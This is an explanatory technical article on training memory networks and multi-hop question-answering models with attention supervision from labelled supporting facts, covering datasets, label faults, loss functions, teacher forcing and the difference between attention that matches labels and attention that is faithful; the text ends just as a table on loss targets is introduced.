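# Supervising attention with labelled supporting facts in memory networks: effects on answer accuracy and on the readability of reasoning steps

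## How a memory network answers a question

A question-answering system takes a text and a question about it and returns an answer. Many such systems have an attention mechanism, which gives each sentence of the text a weight and passes on mainly the content of the sentences with high weights. Usually the system learns to set these weights from questions and answers alone. In attention supervision, a person or a program also marks the sentences that the answer to each training question depends on, called supporting facts, and training pushes the system to give these sentences higher weights.

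The method began with memory networks. *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014) proposed a neural network that stores each sentence in its own memory slot, whereas the recurrent networks of the time combined everything they read into one running state. With separate slots, it makes sense to ask which sentence an answer came from, and to train a network to pick that sentence as well as to give the answer.

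### The football story

Here is a short story with a question at the end:

1. John picked up the football.
2. Mary went to the office.
3. John went to the kitchen.
4. Mary went to the garden.
5. Where is the football?

The football is in the kitchen, and working that out takes two sentences. Sentence 1 shows who has the football, and sentence 3 shows where that person is now. Sentence 3 doesn't mention the football, so a search for the question's words would miss it. The sentences about Mary are distractors, and sentence 4 is slightly tricky because a system that always returned the last place in the story would answer "garden".

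The story follows the pattern of bAbI, a set of 20 synthetic question types from *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015). In a small simulator, characters walk between rooms and pick up or drop things, and a simple grammar turns their actions into sentences. The simulated world typically has four characters, six places and three objects, and the text uses a vocabulary of about 150 words. Some question types need a single supporting fact, while others involve counting, deduction or finding a path between rooms. The football question belongs to the type that needs two supporting facts. Each type has 1,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing, and a larger release has 10,000 per type for training.

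In the data, every line of a story has a number, and a question line also includes its answer and the numbers of the lines that support it. The copy on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets, stores the line number, text, answer and supporting lines in separate fields. The football question would be line 5, with "kitchen" as its answer and 1 and 3 as its supporting lines. A story often has several questions. One sample story on the platform has fifteen lines, with a question after every two statements, and its last question, "Where is Sandra?", is supported by line 8. Question lines are numbered too, so anyone who removes them before training also has to renumber the supporting lines in the labels.

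bAbI stories are still in use, mostly inside a harder benchmark named BABILong, which hides them in long stretches of irrelevant text. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) uses its three-fact questions, padded with passages from English-language books, and describes them as not yet saturated even by frontier models. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) evaluates on the first five question types.

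### Soft reading, hop by hop

*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) describes the network that is easiest to follow on paper. The network turns each sentence i into two vectors, mᵢ and cᵢ, which are lists of numbers (20 or 50 numbers each in the bAbI experiments). It compares mᵢ with the question, and cᵢ holds the content it passes on if the sentence matches. In the simplest version, both are sums of learned vectors for the sentence's words. The question becomes a vector u₁ in the same way. These sums don't show when things happened, so the network adds a learned term to each sentence's vectors for the sentence's distance from the question. Without that term, it could not distinguish John's latest move from an earlier one.

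Now the network reads. It compares the question with every sentence and turns the scores into weights:

pᵢ = softmax(u₁·mᵢ) = exp(u₁·mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u₁·mⱼ)

The product u₁·mᵢ is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to one, and the result is the attention distribution. Suppose the four sentences score 3, 0, 1 and 0 (invented numbers, as in the table below). Their exponentials are about 20.1, 1, 2.7 and 1, so sentence 1 gets a weight of 0.81. The network then blends the content vectors in these proportions:

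o₁ = Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ

The blend o₁ is mostly the content of sentence 1, including information about John. The network adds this blend to the question, u₂ = u₁ + o₁, and reads the sentences again with u₂. Each round of reading is called a hop. Nothing in the question favoured John over Mary at the first hop, but u₂ includes information about John, so sentence 3 can score well at the second.

| Sentence | Supporting fact | Weight at hop 1 | Weight at hop 2 |
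|---|---|---|---|
| 1. John picked up the football. | yes | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| 2. Mary went to the office. | no | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3. John went to the kitchen. | yes | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 4. Mary went to the garden. | no | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The second hop yields a blend o₂, made mostly of sentence 3. For the answer, the network multiplies the sum of everything so far by a learned matrix W, which has one row for each possible answer word, and takes another softmax:

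answer = softmax(W(u₂ + o₂))

The network predicts the word with the highest probability, here "kitchen". When Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained networks on all 20 question types together, with 1,000 questions of each type, adding a second hop cut the error rate on two-fact questions from 62% to 15.6%.

Real attention is less tidy than the table suggests. In one of their published examples, John takes some milk, then moves to the hallway, and the question asks where the milk is. Their three-hop network put a weight of 0.88 on the sentence about taking the milk at the first hop and 1.00 on the same sentence at the second. At the third hop, it put a weight of 1.00 on the hallway sentence. The network found both supporting facts, but it used two hops on the first.

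### Hard reading and the two ways to train

At each hop, the original memory networks of 2014 picked only the sentence with the highest matching score. The score for the second pick took in both the question and the first pick, and a last step ranked the possible answer words given the question and the two picked sentences. On the football story, such a network should pick sentence 1, then sentence 3, then the word "kitchen". This is called hard reading, as opposed to the soft reading of the end-to-end network, which blends the sentences. Hard reading makes the steps easier to follow because the last step receives only the two picked sentences, whereas in soft reading every sentence influences the answer a little.

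Hard reading is difficult to train from answers alone. Neural networks learn by small adjustments, each in the direction that would have reduced the error. A small change to a matching score usually leaves the same sentence on top, so a wrong answer doesn't show which sentence the network should have picked. Weston and colleagues therefore labelled the correct sentences for every training question. At test time, the network received only the story and the question. Soft reading avoids the problem because every step from the question to the answer is smooth, so the error in the answer can be used to adjust the attention weights.

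A memory network can be trained in two ways. In answer-only training, which the 2015 papers call weak supervision, the network receives stories, questions and answers, and must learn which sentences matter without labels. In attention supervision, whose older name is strong supervision, it also receives labels for the supporting facts during training, and an extra term in its loss penalises attention to other sentences.

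Soft reading can also use the labels that hard reading needed. Kumar, Ondruska and colleagues (2015) used them this way in *Ask Me Anything*. Their dynamic memory network makes several passes over the story, and on each pass it gives every sentence a gate value between 0 and 1. They trained the gates on bAbI's labels alongside the answers. Their example is also a football question. The first pass should find the sentence where John puts the ball down, and only then does it make sense for a second pass to look for where he was. In the run they show, the second pass also gave some weight to another place John had been, which they found understandable.

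### Right, in agreement, and faithful

We can ask three questions about a trained network and a table of weights like the one above, and much confusion comes from treating the answer to one as the answer to another.

The simplest of the three properties is correctness, which can be checked by comparing the network's answer with the correct one, without looking at attention. Label agreement is how closely the attention matches the labelled supporting facts. It is high in the table, where the sentence with the most attention is a supporting fact at both hops. Faithfulness is how well the attention shows what the network's answer depends on. Faithfulness can't be determined from the labels, because they describe what the question requires regardless of how the network answers it.

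In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make this distinction for explanations of language systems in general, separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided labels, because such labels reflect people's ideas of what the model ought to do. bAbI's labels come from a simulator, but the objection still applies because they also record a correct route to the answer rather than the network's route. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) uses agreement with human-marked text as a proxy for plausibility and reports that, for some kinds of explanation, this agreement trades off against one common measure of faithfulness. Sun considers measuring faithfulness an open problem.

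A network can answer correctly and its attention can fully match the labels without that attention being faithful. Suppose that, through a quirk of the simulator, the football ends up in the kitchen in every training story. A two-hop end-to-end network trained on these stories with attention supervision learns to put its weight on the right sentences because the extra loss term rewards it for doing so. But since u₂ is u₁ + o₁, the last equation computes the answer from W(u₁ + o₁ + o₂), so the question vector u₁ also reaches the answer without passing through memory. The network can therefore learn to answer "kitchen" whenever the question mentions "football", without using the sentences it attends to.

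Suppose the score for "kitchen" gets 6 points from the question (u₁), none from o₁ and half a point from o₂. On the football story, the network attends to sentence 1, then sentence 3, and answers "kitchen". If sentence 3 instead reads "John went to the bathroom", the attention stays the same because it follows John. "Bathroom" now gets half a point from o₂, but "kitchen" keeps its 6 points from the question. The network still answers "kitchen" because sentence 3 adds too little to the scores to change the answer.

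Faithfulness can be a matter of degree. The same network might handle the milk properly if the milk appeared in different rooms during training. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for judging faithfulness this way, since an explanation may be faithful enough for some tasks or inputs but not others.

The real bAbI data does not have that quirk, but it has others. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained a memory network on two-fact stories whose questions they had replaced with random ones, and it still gave the right answer 86% of the time. With the real question and a random story, it was right only 17% of the time, about what guessing among six places would give. This shows that a shortcut is available that uses the story and not the question, so a right answer is weak evidence that the network took the intended two steps. It does not prove that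 a network given the proper questions takes the shortcut.

Supervision also makes agreement with the labels weaker evidence that the network uses the supporting facts. When attention settles on those facts after answer-only training, as in the milk example, it does so because this helped the network answer, which is at least some reason to think the network uses them. After attention supervision, attention matches the labels because the network was trained directly to match them. The same problem applies to newer models. *Attend to Evidence* (2026), which supervises attention on image regions, notes that well-aligned attention does not by itself show that the model relies on the evidence, and tests for reliance separately by hiding the evidence.

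### Why supervise attention at all

One reason to label supporting facts is that the network can learn from fewer examples. In a story of 20 sentences, two hops can land on 400 different ordered pairs of sentences, and under answer-only training the only clue to the right pair is a one-word answer. With six possible places, a blind guess at that word is right about one time in six. Labels identify the right pair directly. With them, the improved memory network of Weston and colleagues needed 500 training questions to reach 95% accuracy on the two-fact type. The end-to-end network, which had no labels, did not reach 95% with 1,000, though the two networks also differ in other ways. Even so, the bAbI paper calls labelling a "far stronger form of supervision" than is usually realistic.

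The other reason is to obtain steps that a person can check. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) aligns attention with passages that people have marked as evidence, in a system that retrieves documents for a language model, and lists transparency and trustworthiness among its aims. A reader who receives "kitchen" together with sentences 1 and 3 can confirm the answer in a few seconds, even if the network reached it by a shortcut. But the attention needs to be faithful if the reader also wants to know whether the network will still answer correctly when John goes to the bathroom instead.

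## Choosing and collecting the supporting facts

Training pushes attention towards the labelled facts even when the labels are wrong, so the first decision is what to label and how. The program that generates a simulated story can also produce its labels. With ordinary text, someone has to read it and mark the supporting facts, or the labels have to come from a source that already records how the facts connect.

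### Four sources of labels

bAbI's labels come from the simulator that Weston and colleagues used to generate its stories. The simulator tracks every character and object, so it can work out each answer and record the relevant statements without a human reader.

In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed each crowd worker two Wikipedia paragraphs, usually linked by a hyperlink, and asked for a question that needed both. The worker also marked the sentences that the answer depended on. One question was about the earlier band of a Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the group's album "Apple" was due out. It has five labelled sentences, in no particular order.

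*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset built starting from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. One triple gives the 6th Earl of Exeter as the father of the 7th, and another gives the 5th as the father of the 6th. Together they yield the question "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?" The dataset keeps the triples as labels. It also has sentence labels, which a program assigned by choosing the first sentence of the subject's article that contains the object's name.

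*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) joins existing single-step questions that already had answers and supporting paragraphs, and uses those paragraphs as the labelled supporting facts for the combined question. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Seventeen crowd workers, paid about $11,000 in total, checked the connections and wrote the combined questions.

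| Dataset | Unit labelled | Order | Questions | Measured human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | sentence | a set, but the order can be worked out | 1,000 or 10,000 for training per type, 20 types | none reported |
| HotpotQA | sentence | none | 112,779 | same answer and same exact set of sentences on 52.3% of questions |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | triple and sentence | follows from the triples in chained questions | 192,606 | 92.6 F1 on sentences, 75.6 F1 on triples |
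| MuSiQue | paragraph, one per step | known | 24,814 | 91.4 F1 on paragraphs |

F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that drops when a person leaves out a labelled item or adds an unlabelled one. The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the datasets, because each makes a different comparison. The HotpotQA figure compares the original worker with the closest match among at least three others. The 2WikiMultiHopQA figures compare graduate students with labels that a program made. Ho and colleagues suspect that the score for triples is low partly because people and Wikidata use different names for the same person. The MuSiQue figure compares workers with one another.

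Trivedi and colleagues also gave questions from all three Wikipedia-based datasets to the same workers and asked them to find the supporting paragraphs. The workers' majority choices scored 92.5 F1 on HotpotQA, 99.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 93.9 on MuSiQue, so people can evidently find the right paragraphs in all three. It is harder to agree on which sentences within those paragraphs to choose. Yang and colleagues found less agreement on supporting facts than on answers, and they think this may be because choosing supporting facts is more subjective.

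### What to mark

The labelled units should match the items the model can attend to. A memory network with one slot per sentence can use bAbI's sentence labels directly. MuSiQue's labels mark whole paragraphs, so the network would need one slot per paragraph, or someone would have to mark the supporting sentences.

Even a sentence can be too coarse a label. In *R4C*, Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019) point out that the first marked sentence in the Mother Love Bone example contains two facts, that Malfunkshun made an album and that Malfunkshun is a rock band. Only the second is part of the reasoning, and attention to the sentence can't show which fact a model used. They therefore had workers write each reasoning step as a short statement of subject, relation and object for 4,588 HotpotQA questions. These statements are finer labels, but a network that reads whole sentences has no memory slots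 that match them. For images, the usual unit is a box around a region, and questions in *Attend to Evidence* have one or several boxes.

Order matters because each hop needs its own target. Here is a story from the bAbI paper:

1. John is in the playground.
2. John picked up the football.
3. Bob went to the kitchen.
4. Where is the football?

Sentences 1 and 2 are the supporting facts. A network should attend first to sentence 2, which identifies who has the football, and then to sentence 1. Assigning the labels to hops by line number reverses this order and trains the first hop to find John before the network has connected him with the football.

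Some questions have no single correct order for their supporting facts. To find out whether Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln was born earlier, a reader can look up either birth date first. MuSiQue represents such cases as graphs. One of its questions is when the first establishment that McDonaldization is named after opened in the country where Horndean is located. A reader can identify either McDonald's or England first, but needs both before looking for the date. Labels that fixed the order of those two steps would penalise a network for choosing the other valid order.

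The number of supporting facts can also vary. In another bAbI story, Daniel picks up a football, drops it, gets some milk and takes an apple. The question is how many objects he is holding. A network that counts by adding pick-ups and subtracting drops needs all four sentences, and a longer story could need ten. The improved network of Weston and colleagues handles this by learning whether to read another sentence or stop after each hop. It still needed 10,000 training questions for counting and 5,000 for questions answered with a list.

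### Three faulty labels

A label can be faulty because the same answer has two sources:

1. Mary picked up the milk.
2. Mary went to the garden.
3. Sandra saw the milk in the garden.
4. Where is the milk?

Suppose sentences 1 and 2 of a story together give the answer, and sentence 3 alone also gives it. If the annotator marks only 1 and 2, training penalises attention to sentence 3, and the network learns to ignore a sentence that gives the answer by itself. It may then fail on a story where such a sentence is the only evidence. If the annotator marks all three, the network learns to spread its attention over more sentences than it needs. *Making Document-Level Information Extraction Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) accepts this drawback, requiring the labelled evidence to be sufficient but not every sentence in it to be necessary.

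It is better to record each sufficient set of facts separately. Inoue and colleagues collected three explanations per question. Further explanations by qualified workers scored an average of 69.0 F1 when compared with one of these and 75.6 when compared with all three. Some of that rise comes from differences in wording, such as "is in" and "is located in", and some from scoring each explanation against its best match.

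The second fault is a missing sentence:

1. John picked up the football.
2. Mary went to the office.
3. John went to the kitchen.
4. Where is the football?

An annotator who has just read that John has the football may assume this and mark only sentence 3. The first hop must then go from "football" to a sentence about John, although nothing in the question identifies him. Training will reward any pattern that finds the sentence, such as choosing the latest move, even though that pattern fails when Mary moves last.

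Sometimes the text lacks a fact needed to answer the question. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) describe a question that asks for which film Lauren Bacall's spouse won his only Oscar. The supporting passages mention that she and Humphrey Bogart starred in a radio series, but not that they were married, so no choice of sentences can give a complete set of supporting facts. A model can answer only by guessing or by using what it learned elsewhere, and attention supervision would train it to look as if it had found the answer in the passages.

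People may also disagree about whether a link is missing. In *StepGap* (2026), two trained annotators checked 181 reasoning steps for gaps in the evidence. Their agreement was 0.70 on whether a step had any gap (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but 0.43 on cases where the evidence concerned the right subject without establishing the claim. There were only nine such cases, so the lower figure is uncertain.

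The last fault is a marked sentence that the answer doesn't need:

1. Mary went to the kitchen.
2. Mary went to the garden.
3. Where is Mary?

If the annotator marks both sentences because both are about Mary, the network learns to give weight to a place she has left. With soft reading, equal weights blend the kitchen and garden sentences in equal parts, and the answer step has to separate them. The Mother Love Bone labels arguably have this fault, since one marked sentence gives the year and city in which the band formed.

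The rule that chose 2WikiMultiHopQA's supporting sentences can also make a more harmful mistake. For the fact that Rakel Dink's spouse is Hrant Dink, it picked a sentence describing her as head of the Hrant Dink Foundation. The sentence contains his name but doesn't mention a marriage. A network trained on many such labels would learn to pick sentences by matching names alone. Ho and colleagues filtered out many of these cases, but when they checked 100 of the remaining training questions by hand, 8 had a mismatch between the article and the triple.

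An annotator can look for all three faults by covering parts of the story. If the marked sentences alone don't give the answer, one is missing. If a reader can still find the answer with a marked sentence covered, that sentence is unnecessary. If the unmarked sentences alone give the answer, the story has a second route to it. Inoue and colleagues ran the first check on their written explanations. For 95.2% of them, at least two of three workers said they could answer the question from the explanation alone.

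### How many labels are enough

With labels on every training question, the improved network of Weston and colleagues needed 100 training questions to reach 95% accuracy on basic deduction, 250 on single-fact questions and 500 on three-fact questions. Some types took 1,000, and accuracy on positional reasoning and path finding stayed below 95% even with 10,000. These figures count questions that have both an answer and labels, so they don't show how many of the labels were necessary.

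Researchers can label supporting facts in only some of the data, because the answer part of the loss can use every example and the attention part only the labelled ones. Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, using film reviews and BERT, an early transformer language model. They had 25,000 training reviews rated positive or negative, and another 1,200 in which people had marked the words that justified the rating. Without training on those marks, the words that received the most attention matched the marked words with an F1 score of 27.7. Attention supervision raised this to 43.1, while accuracy on the ratings stayed at about 93%. On a second task, detecting propaganda in news sentences, the F1 score rose from 27.4 to 34.2.

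With fewer than 100 reviews in which people had marked the evidence, supervised attention matched their choices better than the other methods tested. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the fact that supervised attention adds no new parameters to train. With more than 100 such reviews, a separate component for marking evidence did better.

These studies are weak evidence for multi-step questions. A film review often has several phrases that each indicate the rating, and a reader doesn't need one phrase to find the next. Neither study varied the share of labelled examples while supervising attention on multi-step questions. A hundred labels may be a sensible number for a first trial, but there is little reason to expect it to be enough.

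### Labels made by machines

Programs made evidence labels for ordinary text long before the current language models. *A Self-Training Method for Machine Reading Comprehension with Soft Evidence Extraction* (2020) describes labels made by hand-written rules as noisy, and says that methods using them either perform poorly or depend heavily on outside resources. It proposes self-training instead, in which a model's own predictions become labels for further training.

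Newer pipelines use large models for more of the work. The pipeline for *Attend to Evidence* extracts short phrases describing the evidence from each image, question and answer. Other models draw a box around what each phrase describes in the image, and a last step checks the boxes. The method tolerated moderately displaced boxes.

Several comparisons with human judgement are encouraging, but none directly measures how well a language model labels supporting facts for attention training:

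- In *AuthTrace* (2026), a person agreed with a language model's judgements of individual pieces of evidence 91.2% of the time on one measure and 88.4% on another. The person was reviewing the model's decisions, which may produce more agreement than labelling from scratch.
- *DocHop-QA* (2025) reports that automatically matched snippets agreed with human-identified evidence in most of the cases checked.
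- *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) used a language model to classify reasoning errors. It agreed with people less often on MuSiQue than on simpler datasets.

The lower agreement on MuSiQue suggests that machine labels may be least reliable on long chains, which are also the hardest for people to label.

A language model can also check existing labels. Kwon and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, extract triples from the supporting passages and search for a path to the answer. It found no valid path for 2.6% of HotpotQA's training questions, 4.5% of 2WikiMultiHopQA's and 10.8% of MuSiQue's. The shares were higher on the validation questions, reaching 14.2% for MuSiQue. MuSiQue's paragraphs may not contain every reasoning step, even though workers agreed well on them.

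The audit also rejected some sound questions, so these percentages are not exact error rates. One such question asked for the home city of a newspaper that sponsored a peace initiative, which the passages clearly gave as Karachi. Still, training on the rejected questions did harm. Kwon and colleagues trained a model to check other models' reasoning steps. When they added 5,300 examples that had failed the audit, the average accuracy of the systems it assisted fell from 85.6% to 83.0%. That model learned to judge written steps, so the size of the effect on supervised attention could be quite different.

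## Training the attention on the labels

Labels affect a network through its loss, a measure of error that training reduces. Attention supervision adds a term to the answer loss for each hop. This term measures how far the network's choice of sentences is from the labelled supporting facts. Researchers have used several such terms, and two of them can push a sentence's weight in opposite directions on the same story.

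### A margin at each hop

The original memory network picks the sentence with the highest score at each hop, so Weston and colleagues trained the scores themselves. Take a question x with supporting facts f₁ and f₂ and answer r. Their loss adds up three terms:

- Hop 1: Σ max(0, γ − s(x, f₁) + s(x, f′)), over every sentence f′ other than f₁
- Hop 2: Σ max(0, γ − s([x, f₁], f₂) + s([x, f₁], f′)), over every sentence f′ other than f₂
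- Answer: Σ max(0, γ − a([x, f₁, f₂], r) + a([x, f₁, f₂], r′)), over every wrong answer r′

Here s scores a sentence, a scores an answer word, and γ is the margin by which the right choice should outscore any other. Weston and colleagues set γ to 0.1. Suppose the supporting fact, "John picked up the football", scores 0.50 at hop 1 and "Mary went to the office" scores 0.45. The supporting fact leads by 0.05, which is 0.05 short of the margin, so this pair adds 0.05 to the loss. If Mary's sentence scored 0.30, the pair would add nothing to the loss, and training on it would change neither score.

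The functions s and a have separate parameters, so the network learns to score sentences only from the labels, not from the answer term.

To save time, Weston and colleagues sampled wrong sentences and wrong answers at each training step instead of computing the whole sum. The source of such wrong examples matters. Hu and Ji (2026), in *S2LMR*, trained a retriever, a system that finds passages for another model to read, on BABILong's three-fact questions. The retriever found the complete evidence for 99% of test questions when the wrong passages in training came from the same text as the right ones, but for only 28% when they came from other questions. Passages from other questions are easy to reject, so the retriever learns little from them about telling John's latest move from his earlier ones.

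### When hop 1 picks the wrong sentence

The hop 2 term contains f₁, the labelled first fact, even if the network would have selected a different fact. This practice, called teacher forcing, gives hop 2 a correct starting point from the first training step, when hop 1 still selects facts more or less at random.

At test time, hop 2 starts from the sentence the network picked in hop 1. If that sentence is "Mary went to the office", hop 2 must score sentences against both a question about the football and a sentence about Mary, a pair that never occurred in training. The network may well then pick the sentence about Mary's next move and answer "garden".

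Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, measured how wrong passages in a retriever's history affect what it finds next. Their retriever collects passages one at a time, and they first trained it only on histories made of labelled passages. On MuSiQue's four-step questions, 70% of the histories it had built by the third step contained a wrong passage, and 89% did by the fourth. It found another supporting passage 67% of the time when its history was clean, but 28% of the time when the history contained a wrong passage.

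Some of that difference arises because hard questions cause both early and later mistakes. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of the early mistakes themselves, Qiu and colleagues deleted the wrong passages from a fixed set of histories with mistakes. Success rose from 20.8% to 32.1%, so the mistakes themselves do lower success, but most of the gap remained.

Their remedy is to train the retriever on its own histories. At the start of each training round, the current retriever runs on the training questions, and the histories it produces make up half of the training examples. The target is always the earliest supporting passage still missing, even after a mistake. This raised the share of questions with complete evidence in the top five passages from 44.6% to 50.5%. Inserting wrong passages into correct histories instead raised it to 47.9%, about half of the gain, without running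 the retriever during training.

Two earlier papers dealt with the same problem. *Locate Then Ask* (2022) breaks a question into simpler ones and trains the generator of these questions on predicted facts as well as labelled ones. *End-to-End Beam Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2023) keeps several candidate chains at each hop, so that a wrong first choice doesn't determine the result.

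Hu and Ji found that training on labelled histories worked better than training on predicted ones, the opposite of what Qiu and colleagues found. They tested both methods on 100 BABILong questions with 400,000 candidate passages each. A wrong passage outscored the right one on 12% of questions after training on predicted histories, compared with 4% after training on labelled histories.

The two results may be compatible. Qiu and colleagues kept labelled histories for half of the examples and did not let a mistake change the target. Hu and Ji's retriever also makes few mistakes on BABILong, so training it on mistakes would rarely help. It seems sensible to start with labelled histories and add the model's own histories if its first pick is often wrong on held-out questions.

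Soft reading avoids most of this problem. The second hop of an end-to-end network starts from u₂ = u₁ + o₁, where o₁ is the network's own blend in both training and testing. A label changes the weights that produce o₁ but doesn't replace o₁. A smaller mismatch can remain, because attention is usually more accurate on the training stories than on new ones.

### Cross-entropy on the gates

For the dynamic memory network, Kumar and colleagues combined the two kinds of error in one objective:

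J = α·CE(gates) + β·CE(answers)

CE is cross-entropy, which for a single correct item is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives it. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. α and β weight the attention and answer parts of the loss. Kumar and colleagues began with α at 1 and β at 0, which trains only the attention, and later set β to 1 as well. When the answer part starts to learn, the network is already passing it mostly the right sentences.

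It is not clear that attention needs this head start. Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah (2016), in *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation*, compared several schedules in a translation system, whose attention should fall on the source words behind each translated word. They used a combined error score, for which lower is better:

| Schedule | Error score |
|---|---|
| No attention supervision | 14.24 |
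| Attention first, then both together | 13.87 |
| Both together from the start | 13.36 |
| Attention first, then frozen while the rest trains | 20.40 |

The schedule in the second row is close to Kumar and colleagues'. It did better than no supervision, but training both parts together from the start did better still. Freezing the attention was by far the worst choice, presumably because the translation errors could no longer correct it. These results cover one language pair, and a network that reads in several hops may benefit more from training the attention first.

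Kumar and colleagues also add an end-of-passes item to the story, and the dynamic memory network stops reading when its gates select that item. For three passes over the football story, the targets would be sentence 1, sentence 3 and the end item. The improved memory network of Weston and colleagues has a similar stop item with its own learned vector, and a limit of ten hops in case the network never selects it.

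In the first version of the dynamic memory network, each gate is a sigmoid, a function that turns a score into a number between 0 and 1 without regard to the other sentences. The network goes through the story in order and updates a running state:

new state = gate × update + (1 − gate) × old state

A gate near zero leaves the state almost unchanged, but small changes accumulate over many steps. If 20 distractors with gates of 0.1 follow the supporting fact, only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the earlier state remains.

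Kumar and colleagues also tried applying a softmax to the same scores and taking a weighted sum of the sentences, as in the end-to-end network. This gave better results. They think this is probably because a softmax encourages the network to concentrate on only a few sentences, which suits labels that select one sentence per pass. Raising one sentence's score under a softmax lowers the weight of all the others, whereas with sigmoid gates the network has to learn to close each gate separately.

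The softmax is a worse fit for labels that mark many items. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports that supervising softmax weights directly did not work on its tasks, where people had marked individual words as useful or not. Five marked words can't all have a weight of 1, because the weights must sum to 1. The paper instead applies the loss to a sigmoid of each score. This loss measures overlap with the marked words, so that the many unmarked words don't dominate it. The model still uses the softmax to compute its attention.

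### Why labels help early in training

Labels are most useful at the start of training, when attention is spread thinly over the whole story. At that stage, the attention loss can change the score of a labelled sentence more strongly than the answer loss can.

Call that score sᵢ, so that pᵢ is the softmax of the scores and o = Σⱼ pⱼcⱼ is the blend. Raising sᵢ changes its own weight at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and every other weight pⱼ at the rate −pᵢpⱼ. The effect on the blend is therefore

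∂o/∂sᵢ = pᵢcᵢ − pᵢ Σⱼ pⱼcⱼ = pᵢ(cᵢ − o)

Let g be the gradient of the answer loss with respect to o, a vector that shows how the loss changes as the blend changes. Then

∂L(answer)/∂sᵢ = pᵢ g·(cᵢ − o)

So the answer loss raises a sentence's score when its content would improve the answer more than the current blend does. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) derive the same expression for transformers in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that the expression has the same form as a standard reinforcement learning rule, which makes an action more likely if it did better than average.

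For the attention loss, let tᵢ be the attention target, with the tᵢ summing to one. The cross-entropy is

L(attention) = −Σᵢ tᵢ log pᵢ = −Σᵢ tᵢsᵢ + log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

and its gradient is

∂L(attention)/∂sᵢ = pᵢ − tᵢ

If the memory holds 50 sentences, the most that Sukhbaatar and colleagues kept, and all have equal weight, each weight is 0.02. The answer gradient for the supporting fact is then multiplied by 0.02. The attention gradient for the same sentence is 0.02 − 1 = −0.98, and because it is negative, training raises the sentence's score. The small weight therefore greatly weakens the answer loss's signal at the start of training, though the attention loss isn't exactly 49 times stronger, since g·(cᵢ − o) may be larger or smaller than 1.

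The handicap grows with a second hop. For the model to answer the football question correctly, the score of sentence 1 at hop 1 has to affect the score of sentence 3 at hop 2, which then has to affect the answer. Each of the two softmaxes on this route contributes a factor of 0.02, for a product of 0.0004. Attention supervision gives each hop its own target, so hop 1 can learn before hop 2 becomes useful.

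The direction of the answer gradient is also unreliable at first because it depends on the content vectors, which start out random. A distractor may therefore happen to improve the answer more than the supporting fact does. Agarwal and colleagues describe a feedback loop that can make this advantage permanent. A sentence with more weight receives larger updates to its content, which make it more useful for the answer, and its weight then grows further.

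This may partly explain why answer-only training was erratic in the end-to-end network. On some question types it sometimes failed badly depending on the random starting values, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained each network ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error. They also tried removing the softmax from the hops at first and restoring it later, which seemed to help avoid poor solutions. Without the softmax, the blend is Σᵢ sᵢcᵢ and the answer gradient is g·cᵢ, which is not scaled down by a small pᵢ.

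There is some direct evidence that supervising attention speeds up early learning. Liu, Utiyama and colleagues (2016) argue in *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention* that it eases the vanishing gradient problem because it acts closer to the input than the translation loss does. In their experiment, the supervised system translated much better early in training and was steadier later, although it needed more updates to reach its best score.

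Not every attention loss has this advantage. Squared error, ½Σᵢ(pᵢ − tᵢ)², has the gradient

pᵢ[(pᵢ − tᵢ) − Σⱼ pⱼ(pⱼ − tⱼ)]

The gradient again contains the small factor pᵢ. With 50 equally weighted sentences and one target, this makes the gradient on the target about −0.02 instead of −0.98.

Liu and colleagues compared squared error, cross-entropy and a third loss, the negative logarithm of the summed products of weights and targets. Cross-entropy gave the best translations, scoring 40.0 points on the usual quality measure, against 39.6 for the product loss and 39.4 for squared error. But *On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries* (2020) tested the same three losses in a system that turns questions into database queries, and squared error beat cross-entropy by 0.6%. The differences are small in both studies. Cross-entropy is mathematically the better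 choice when the story is long and attention starts out even.

### One target or two

The football story has two supporting facts, sentences 1 and 3. Suppose hop 1 currently gives the four sentences scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0. The weights are then 0.711, 0.096, 0.096 and 0.096. Most of the weight is already on sentence 1, as it should be, because hop 1 is meant to locate the fact about who has the football.

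The table shows four ways to use the labels at this hop. The last four columns show the push on each score, which is the negative gradient. Training raises a score when its push is positive.

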